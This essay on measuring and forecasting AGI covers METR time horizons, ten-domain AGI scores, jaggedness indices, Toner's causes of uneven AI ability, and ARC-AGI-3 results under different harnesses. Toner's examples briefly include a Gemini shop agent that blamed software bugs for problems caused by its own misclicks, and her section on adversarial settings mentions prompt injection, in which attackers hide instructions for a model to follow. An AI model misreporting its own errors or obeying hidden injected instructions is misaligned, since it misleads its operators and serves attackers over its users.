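METR's own evidence supports the critic on the level of ability. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task or whether a mistake would use up a limited resource. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR also reports that models perform substantially worse when reviewers judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

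How long a task takes also depends heavily on familiarity with the job. In a small experiment with real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as well as their horizons predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, but worse than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to perhaps 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project. The gap between contractors and maintainers equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the horizon, or about 9 to 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

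The critic has less support on the pace of progress. Kwa and colleagues split their tasks into a tidier and a messier half and found similar trends in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier one. This suggests that AI reaches a given time horizon later on messy tasks but improves at a similar rate, as it does in domains with shorter horizons. But even the messier half consisted of software and research tasks that a program could score. Models might improve at very different rates at writing code to a checkable specification and at negotiating with a difficult supplier, and METR's suite contains nothing like the negotiation.

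## Two ways to score an uneven profile

A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, but it doesn't measure the model's memory, vision or reasoning separately. Two groups of researchers have proposed scoring such abilities one at a time against human performance, then summarising the results in a single number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up scores in ten domains, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI. Morris and colleagues calculate how widely a system's abilities are spread around their average. A forecaster could use the first number to estimate how far away AGI is, and the second to check whether the gaps between abilities are closing, as the weaker version of the cone picture requires.

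### Ten domains from the study of human intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. The definition leaves out physical skill and doesn't depend on whether the system can replace workers. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models.

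The test based on the definition uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities. Over the past century, psychologists have given people many tests and used factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges these findings in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering the gist of a story, at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

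The framework takes ten broad abilities and gives each a maximum of 10 points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
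| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, events and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, arithmetic, reaction times | 3 | 3 |
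| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The framework describes tasks and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a model on the tasks and award the points, so two graders may reach different totals.

GPT-5 scored zero in only one whole domain, long-term memory storage. It also scored zero on several narrower abilities: avoiding invented facts, reasoning about images, holding sounds in mind, keeping a rhythm, and working out an unstated rule from feedback. Its three points for speed came from reading, writing and arithmetic, and it scored zero on the other seven speed tests, which include reaction time and moving a pointer. About a third of its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked.

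Full marks correspond to the ability of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has the full 10 points for mathematics, so a model that proved new theorems would score no higher. The cap prevents the distortion in the five-skill example, where coding far above human level made up for poor memory. It also keeps the total from showing whether a model is far above human level in any one skill.

The equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If memory storage counted for a third of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 42 per cent instead of 57. The choice of domains is also open to question, because the theory describes how people differ. Almost everyone can form new memories, so human tests measure how well they do it. GPT-5 can't do it at all, and a theory based on human differences gives little guidance on how many points a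 machine should lose for that.

### Capability contortions

Users can easily overlook the missing memory. A developer can put an entire codebase, or the record of earlier conversations, into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The model then seems to remember last week's decisions, although it is rereading the whole record.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to compensate for a weakness. Here, a large working memory stands in for long-term storage. In their other example, a model that often misremembers facts can look them up with search, which hides both its unreliable recall and its lack of any lasting record of its own experience.

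However, long contexts take a lot of compute and can overload the model's attention. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the method fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. A forecaster who sees a model do a day's work very well may therefore assume that it will soon be able to do a month's work, and predict AGI too early.

Researchers disagree about whether a contortion should count as the real ability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework, to judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a memory made of files and searches could pass if it worked well enough. They admit that this can confuse the result, because a system that looks up historical events on the internet shows that it can search but reveals nothing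 about its memory. They say the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

Burnell and colleagues' rule is generally better for forecasting, because an employer cares whether an assistant applies last month's instructions and has little reason to care where it stored them. But the rule requires tests long enough for the workaround to fail, because a system using the workaround would get full marks on a memory test that fits into one context window.

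### Averages and bottlenecks

Suppose one system scores 5 out of 10 in all ten domains, while another scores 10 in five domains and 0 in the other five. Both score 50 per cent overall. The first would be mediocre at everything, while the second might be brilliant at mathematics but unable to remember or see anything.

The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, separates the two systems. It is 5 for the even system and 0 for the uneven one, because a single zero makes the product zero. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, penalises low scores even more heavily. A third system, with five 9s and five 1s, has an arithmetic mean of 5, a geometric mean of 3 and a harmonic mean of 1.8.

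| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 5s | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Five 9s and five 1s | 5 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Five 10s and five 0s | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the ordinary average with a whole family of means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores, and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p approaches −∞. Fourati's combined score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

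On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58 per cent, one point above the current total, and a geometric mean of 16 per cent. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, which would make its geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of human level. If the replacement were 1 per cent of human level, the geometric mean would be about 39 per cent. The combined score also depends on this arbitrary constant, so neither it nor the geometric mean reliably measures how far GPT-5 is from AGI.

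The method is more useful for showing which improvement matters most. Fourati imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent on memory storage instead of 0. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 per cent. Even allowing for the artificial starting point, this fits the intuition that a little memory would help GPT-5 more than further improvement in its best subjects.

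Fourati also applies the method to 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, where the choice of mean changes the ranking. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 58 against 57 per cent, but a lower geometric mean, about 40 against 42. GPT-5.1's geometric mean is lowered by its scores of 3.5 per cent on finding items on a computer screen and 1 per cent on a set of very hard contest problems. The first score shows a weakness compared with people. Nearly all well-educated adults would presumably fail the contest problems too, so a near-zero score there doesn't show that a system falls short of human generality.

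A measure that heavily penalizes low scores makes sense only if every item on the list is essential. Fourati argues that reasoning depends on working memory and learning on durable storage, so a serious weakness in either limits the whole system. This argument is convincing for memory but much less so for musical judgement or keeping a beat, which are also among the narrow abilities in the AGI score, because many intelligent people can do neither.

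Hendrycks and colleagues accept the main criticism of averages, warning that a system that scored 90 per cent but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total score.

A very high average guarantees some balance. Each of the ten domains is worth at most 10 points, so a system with a total of S must have at least S − 90 points in its weakest domain. A system with a total of 57, or even 90, could still have a zero in one domain, but a system with a total of 95 must have at least 5 points in every domain.

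### From a halfway score to a date

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher in total. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100 per cent in early 2029. This forecast follows the cone picture, but the scores for individual domains give it little support. Memory storage stayed at zero, memory retrieval at 4 and speed at 3, so a straight line for any of these domains never reaches 10.

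Adam Khoja, one of the researchers behind the score, and Hiscott make a better forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) by asking what it would take to close each gap. They distinguish ordinary engineering from a standard breakthrough, such as the first reasoning models, and from a change as fundamental as the transformer, the design underlying today's language models.

They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent a year later, while people average 88.9. On a test of navigating a remembered space, the same models rose from 38.8 to 59.7 per cent. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30 per cent of questions on a test of factual recall, but Anthropic's models invented them much less often. GPT-5's zero for avoiding invented facts therefore reflected that model more than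 the limits of the technology. Progress was weakest on judging whether events in a video were physically plausible, where the best models did only slightly better than chance.

Some gaps may also share a cause. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models are good at reasoning but poor at visual perception. Weak perception lowers GPT-5's scores in several domains, including reasoning, working memory and speed, so better perception could raise them all at once. This is a good reason to expect some gaps to close at similar times, as the cone picture predicts.

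Memory storage is the exception. Current models stop learning when training ends, and Khoja and Hiscott think they will need a breakthrough to keep learning from experience, though probably one no larger than the first reasoning models. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Since such a score requires more than 5 points for memory storage, his forecast depends heavily on when the breakthrough comes. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the same dates.

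Published totals can't yet confirm this. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which don't reflect the rapid progress since GPT-5. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reported in July that deployed models still lacked human-like continual learning. A model trained on new material in sequence tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

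The lack of current scores mattered in September, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's blog post, agreed with Huang using its own definition, which requires a system to learn skills, collaborate and build tools. But Forrester found that Astra's learning "dies with the run". On the ten-domain definition, that would leave the largest gap in GPT-5's profile mostly unfilled, even if Astra had full marks in every other domain.

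### Measuring the spread

The AGI score shows how much of the profile is missing, but not how uneven the rest is. Morris and colleagues designed their jaggedness index to measure unevenness separately from the general level.

For each task i, they take the system's score xᵢ, subtract the human average μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how much people's scores vary. The result is the system's distance above or below the average person. They then clip the distance at a limit C, for which they suggest 3:

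zᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)).

Without a limit, one task on which AI is vastly better than people could dominate the calculation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped distances:

J = √((1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²),

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the distances. J ranges from 0, for a perfectly even system, to C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

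| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual reasoning score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| Distance in mathematics | – | – | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Distance in visual reasoning | – | – | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index J | – | – | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the distance in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the distance in visual reasoning is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the distances, or (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, J is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The newer model improved on both tests, but its distance rose about five times as much in visual reasoning as in mathematics, so its profile is more even.

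Two tasks can illustrate the method, but they are too few to show whether Gemini's profile became more even overall. Morris and colleagues leave measuring real profiles to future research.

### What can change the index

J can fall simply because a test has a maximum score. A perfect result is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore gain at most 0.51 in mathematics but 2.59 in visual reasoning. As models approach full marks on both tests, J moves towards 0.47 however uneven their real abilities are. If J fell from 1.50 to 0.91, part of the reason could be that the mathematics test had no harder questions, rather than that the gap in ability was closing.

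Clipping has a similar effect. Suppose a system is 3, 5 and 12 standard deviations above people on three tasks. With a limit of 3, all three distances become 3 and J is 0, the value for a perfectly even system. Without clipping, J would be about 3.9. Any system above the limit on every task therefore scores as perfectly even. Even before then, growth from 3 to 12 standard deviations on a single task leaves J unchanged. Morris and colleagues call the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th. That would make the limit easier to interpret, but it would still hide growth above the best people.

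The choice of tasks matters at least as much. A system might be 2 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 1 below them in visual reasoning. One test of each gives a J of 1.5, while nine mathematics tests and one visual test give 0.9 for the same system. Developers tend to have more tests for the abilities they work on most, so using readily available benchmarks could make a system look much more even than it is.

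Morris and colleagues offer three ways to choose the tasks. The first is to use a list of cognitive abilities, which has only ten to twenty entries, but nobody has shown that each ability predicts practical work. The second is to use a list of job skills, which is closer to everyday use but can be very long. One European list has about 14,000 skills. The third is to select tasks by how people use AI, which is informative about present effects but will always lag behind new capabilities.

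The comparison group can also distort J. The worked example compares the models with people skilled enough to enter a selective competition for the mathematics scores, but with a broader group for the visual scores. Compared with ordinary adults, both Gemini models would probably exceed the limit of 3 in competition mathematics. J would still fall, from 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, but both models would look considerably more uneven.

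A single score per task also hides unevenness within the task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes how a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other irregularities, such as larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, and answers that become less accurate when a model reasons for longer. J measures only differences between tasks, so a system with a J of zero could still be unpredictable from one question to the next.

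### A floor with spikes above it

A low J can describe a system that is equally bad at everything, so Morris and colleagues use it only alongside a measure of level. That measure is the floor, which is set by the system's weakest relevant abilities, and they would track the system's spikes separately. Forecasters then have to predict when the floor will reach human level and which abilities will be far above human level before it does.

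Morris and colleagues argue that a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely, because a complex attack requires reasoning, planning and knowledge of a field together. They also expect that a system with a moderately high floor and the right spikes could transform whole sectors long before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could engineer a pandemic or conduct cyberwarfare as milestones separate from AGI, which may come before or after it. A government can't tell from the AGI score or J when to prepare for these milestones, because neither counts performance above a certain level.

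The floor works well as a definition because it prevents anyone from declaring AGI while a basic ability is missing, but it is much less informative as a measure of progress. If the floor is the lowest of the ten domain scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both at zero, even though their overall scores differ by 30 points.

A less strict floor would ignore some weaknesses. Morris and colleagues sometimes write as if the floor should work this way, describing it as a baseline that can rise while "valleys" remain below. Someone then has to decide which weaknesses to ignore. A forecaster who treats long-term memory as essential would put AGI years later than one who accepts a workaround, even if they agree about every test result.

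Burnell and colleagues would replace the single floor with a profile showing what percentage of people a system outperforms in each of ten faculties. For comparison, they propose testing a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. A system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work, while one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. So far, they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems.

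Their ten faculties also differ from the ten domains of the AGI score. The list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), but leaves out speed as a separate faculty. They criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI score, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build new evaluations for the framework. Until such tests exist, a system's weakest ability may be one nobody has measured, so its floor may be lower than any published profile suggests.

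### If the unevenness is temporary

Morris and colleagues concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the skills it lacks. If this closed its gaps before AGI, the weaker version of the cone picture would be right.

This depends on when AI gains the ability to keep learning, which was GPT-5's worst domain. A system that can't retain what it practises will probably struggle to improve its other weak abilities. If continual learning comes late, the profile could stay uneven almost until AGI, and society would have to deal with the spikes for years. If it comes early, other weak abilities might catch up quickly, and forecasts that extend their present slow trends would predict AGI too late.

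Repeated measurements of J could help distinguish these possibilities if researchers kept the same tasks and human sample and chose tests on which models still score well below the maximum. A steady fall in J over several model generations would support the view that the unevenness is temporary. The fall from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is a single step measured on two tests, one of which was already nearly saturated.

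## The ARC-AGI puzzles and whether gaps close

Until someone tracks the jaggedness index over several generations of models, the best evidence on whether unevenness fades comes from individual gaps. The fairest cases are gaps that someone described as deep before anyone knew whether they would close. In December 2025, an essayist discussing how to draw AI's progress described gaps on two sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, as deep.

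### The blob and the star

In 2025 the writer Tomas Pueyo sketched AI as a blob growing inside a circle that contained everything a human job requires, such as creativity, logic, empathy and planning. The blob started small and irregular, then bulged out of the circle in places, and finally covered the whole circle and much of the space around it. Pueyo labelled this last stage AGI. His sketch is the weaker version of the cone picture, in which gaps exist but growth fills them.

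The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew the blob as a star. With each generation its points grow longer, while the gaps between them stay almost as deep. He then drew human ability as another star, with its points in different places. The Algorithmic Bridge's December essay, *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts the exchange and mostly sides with Fraser. It argues that developers can easily improve what AI already does best but struggle to improve what it does worst.

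Taken literally, Fraser's first star means that AGI never arrives, however long the points become. The essay, however, allows that AI might eventually outgrow the human star altogether, though over years or decades rather than months.

The star shape of human ability reflects evolution. People read faces and handle objects well, but they are poor at probability and mental arithmetic. Drawing human ability as a star instead of a circle doesn't change when AI reaches human level in any direction, because the circle was only a choice of scale. But the star is a useful reminder that people choose the directions. A list of tasks taken from human jobs includes few that people are very bad at, so it shows AI's gaps much more fully than people's.

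### Toner's four causes

Fraser's drawing doesn't explain why the gaps would last. Toner had offered four reasons in a talk at a Berkeley conference in October 2025. Her examples came from models of the previous year or so. Some models answered about half of the doctoral-level questions in GPQA but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. A Gemini model running an online shop attributed sales problems to software bugs, when it had mostly been clicking in the wrong place. Claude, running a small shop at Anthropic, did not accept $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss.

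Her first cause is that some work is much easier to check than other work. Companies can train models on a verifiable reward in mathematics and code, but not in business strategy, where nobody may know for years whether a decision was right. Toner also gives the example of arranging a child's summer camps, where a parent has to balance dates, reviews and friends' plans. This isn't intellectually difficult, but it would be hard to write a program that scores the result.

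Another cause is access to context. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model's context window. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, recognise outdated guidance, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. Little of this knowledge exists as text. A company that built a system to do this work would probably have to start again for the next university.

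AI is also harder to use where someone is trying to make it fail. A scientist and her students all want their AI to work, but a company whose AI reads messages from the public has to expect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text for the model to follow. Armed forces face opponents with strong reasons to look for such weaknesses. Toner accepts that models are getting harder to fool, but expects large differences between industries to remain.

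The last cause is physical work, including the physical part of jobs that look purely cognitive. An event planner can do most things by video call but learns something by walking through the venue. Robots can already mix and test some new materials. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds they don't quite fit, and builds others. An experienced colleague could advise him remotely, but that advice would draw on decades of hands-on work. Toner doubts that an AI without such experience could advise him as well, even though cognitive tasks are commonly defined as "anything one can do remotely."

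These causes explain why she dislikes the vertical axis on Aschenbrenner's chart, which she calls her least favourite of all time. An axis that runs from preschooler to AI researcher can show only one ability. It leads readers to follow the line to its end, when she thinks they should ask which abilities arrive first, how far apart they arrive, and how intensively people can use each one. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates. Everyone knows the temperature will even out eventually, but for a long time the fluid has very hot and very cold patches.

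Toner says that continued unevenness is compatible with AI surpassing people at most or all things in the long run, and with severe disruption soon. She and Pueyo could therefore agree about the long-run outcome and still disagree about every stage before it.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the original ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a solver handles something new, rather than how much it has learned. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike most definitions, this one excludes a system that matches people at every existing task but needs far more practice than people do to learn a new one.

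Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows the solver a few pairs of small coloured grids, typically two to six. The same unknown rule has turned one grid into the other in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples such as completing a pattern, letting objects fall as if under gravity, and removing everything except the largest shape. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder for machines than those in ARC-AGI-1, but people without training have solved all of them.

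ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this as a change from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly.

The scoring changed too. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the model needs a, it scores

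min(1, (h / a)²).

With a baseline of 20 actions, a model that takes 40 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 200 scores 1 per cent. A model that beats the baseline gets no bonus. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight because they require a better understanding of the game.

People collectively can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a person chosen at random might fail some. The designers gave each game to ten people and kept it if at least two completed it independently. Many games had six or more successful players. Someone who completed every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25 per cent by the formula applied to AI. For ARC-AGI-1, Morris and colleagues used a human average of 64.2 per cent in their jaggedness index.

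The baseline also varies between accounts. At launch, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, uses the median player among those who completed the level, which is an easier standard. Because the scoring formula squares the baseline, a baseline 1.4 times as high doubles a slow model's score.

### Two gaps that narrowed quickly

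Both gaps named in the December essay have narrowed sharply.

| Date | Best ARC-AGI-2 score | Best ARC-AGI-3 score, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | – |
| March 2026 | 84.6% | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% |

OpenAI itself reported the 95.0 per cent for ARC-AGI-2, in the table in *GPT-6 Astra*. The 0.50 per cent for ARC-AGI-3 is Claude Opus 4.6's score in an April revision of the benchmark's paper. The first version gave that model 0.25 per cent and listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the top scorer, with 0.37 per cent. These differences are very small compared with the later rise.

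Almost all of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came in the summer. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent in the spring, and Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5 per cent. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalously good for an AI but scandalously bad compared with a person. The same model had reportedly helped train another model and was solving research problems in mathematics. The essay predicted that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. Later that month Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra doubled that in early September.

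A forecaster who treated these puzzles as the last obstacle to AGI and extended the early rise from 0.50 to 1.5 per cent in a straight line would have put success more than a decade away. Forecasters could make the same kind of error with any skill on the flat part of one of Barak's S-curves. This also matters for readiness, because a gap that can close this fast is a poor safeguard. Anyone who assumed in March that AI could not navigate an unfamiliar interactive system would have been wrong in less than six months, at least for small games.

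But the same table also gives the star picture some support. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was already above 80 per cent. Models had nearly mastered one kind of unfamiliar puzzle but could solve almost none of another, although untrained people managed both. If both tests depended on a single ability to handle novelty, the gain on the first should have carried over to the second much sooner than it did.

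### Why one model has two scores

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes its moves back.

In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model writes notes as it plays and selects which to keep. The rest of its reasoning is discarded after each action. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress the record of play into a summary when it gets too long (compaction).

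| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. In the standard harness, Astra therefore mostly lacked a good record of its earlier play, not the ability to work out rules. On the games it solved in both set-ups, it also used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster, presumably because it didn't have to work things out again.

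In July, OpenAI had written in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a longstanding mathematics problem and finish a Pokémon game, yet fail at these puzzles. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and compaction, compared with its official score of 7.8 per cent. That is a nearly fivefold increase, but OpenAI claimed only a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

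There is a reasonable case for each harness. The standard one treats every company's models alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter is arguably closer to the conditions in which people set the baseline, because nobody erased the human players' thoughts after each move. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, provided the company reports them and their cost, but he rejects harnesses built with knowledge of the puzzles. Tests with Duke University showed that such a harness may not help with other games. With a harness made by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

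The fair comparison for progress over time is between Sol's 7.8 per cent and Astra's 62.7 per cent, both with the standard harness. The widely repeated jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent combines a better model with a better harness. The 99.9 per cent figure is more relevant to what a customer's system can do, but it is still little evidence about long-term memory, the worst gap in GPT-5's profile. Compaction lets a model remember a game until it ends, which is another case of a large working memory substituting for lasting storage.

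Astra's two results were still the ones being cited at the end of October, when the news site EconoTimes (2026) reviewed them. The software maker Strands Agents has since claimed a slightly higher score. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that result for Opus 5 with the developers' own harness, compared with the model's official 30.16 per cent. Claims like this are hard to weigh because most outside results are self-reported and use puzzles that are already public, as ARC Prize warns on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

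### General improvement or practice?

A gap can close because models have become more capable in general or because companies trained them on the kind of task they were failing. The cone picture depends on the first explanation. If companies have to close each gap separately, the gaps that nobody works on could last indefinitely.

ARC Prize has evidence of general improvement. In its notes from the games, Astra recorded objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation that it invented as it played. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could complete the games, since a model might succeed only by trying far more moves. Instead, once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

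The case that practice on similar games raised scores is strongest for Opus 5. ARC Prize credited the model's July result to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games without seeing the test itself. Opus 5 was statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzles, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

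A model can score well on ARC puzzles without general ability, and high scores carry over poorly even to the next version of the test. Cognizant reports that a very small model, with 75 million parameters, solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test. It was trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, and training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours in total on one chip. It can't write a sentence or do anything else. On ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format, it solved about 17 per cent.

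The speed of the rise can't settle the question. Between spring 2025 and September 2026 the best value on Epoch's index rose by about 20 points, from 147 to 167. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, as in the earlier illustrations, that would lift a score of 3 per cent to only about 19 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 would require a slope of about 0.32. Models may have improved at these puzzles much more than they did in general. Or the puzzles may be so alike that a model able to solve some of them can soon solve nearly all, which would make the curve steep without any special training.

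Both explanations are probably partly right. A model trained only on ARC-style games would be unlikely to top so many other tests at the same time, as Astra did. But these puzzles are ideal for training with verifiable rewards, because a program can check whether a grid is correct or a game is won, and developers can easily make new ones. Models' rapid improvement on them is evidence against Fraser's idea of permanent gaps, but it fits Toner's account, which predicts fast progress wherever a program can mark the answer.

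### Gaps that people went looking for

ARC Prize designs each version of ARC-AGI to measure what it calls the residual gap between AI and AGI. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so finding some reveals little about how many exist. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of simple puzzle and AI fails at 50 of them. AI will score near zero on a benchmark built from those 50. If AI fails at only five a year later, it will also score near zero on a new benchmark built from those five, even though nine-tenths of the gaps have closed.

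After publication, selection works in the other direction, because famous gaps are likely to close faster than the average gap. A famous benchmark with a prize gives companies a reason to close the gap it measures, while mastering Georgetown's grant websites would bring them little prestige. The rise from 3 to 95 per cent in 16 months shows how quickly developers can improve on a well-defined, widely watched weakness.

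Secret tests reduce this second bias. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis, which publishes a widely used ranking of models, gave a large share of its index to secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, while expensive American models did well, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. The Chinese models may have been trained for the familiar tests. But the revision also changed the kind of task, so they may be worse at handling ambiguity.

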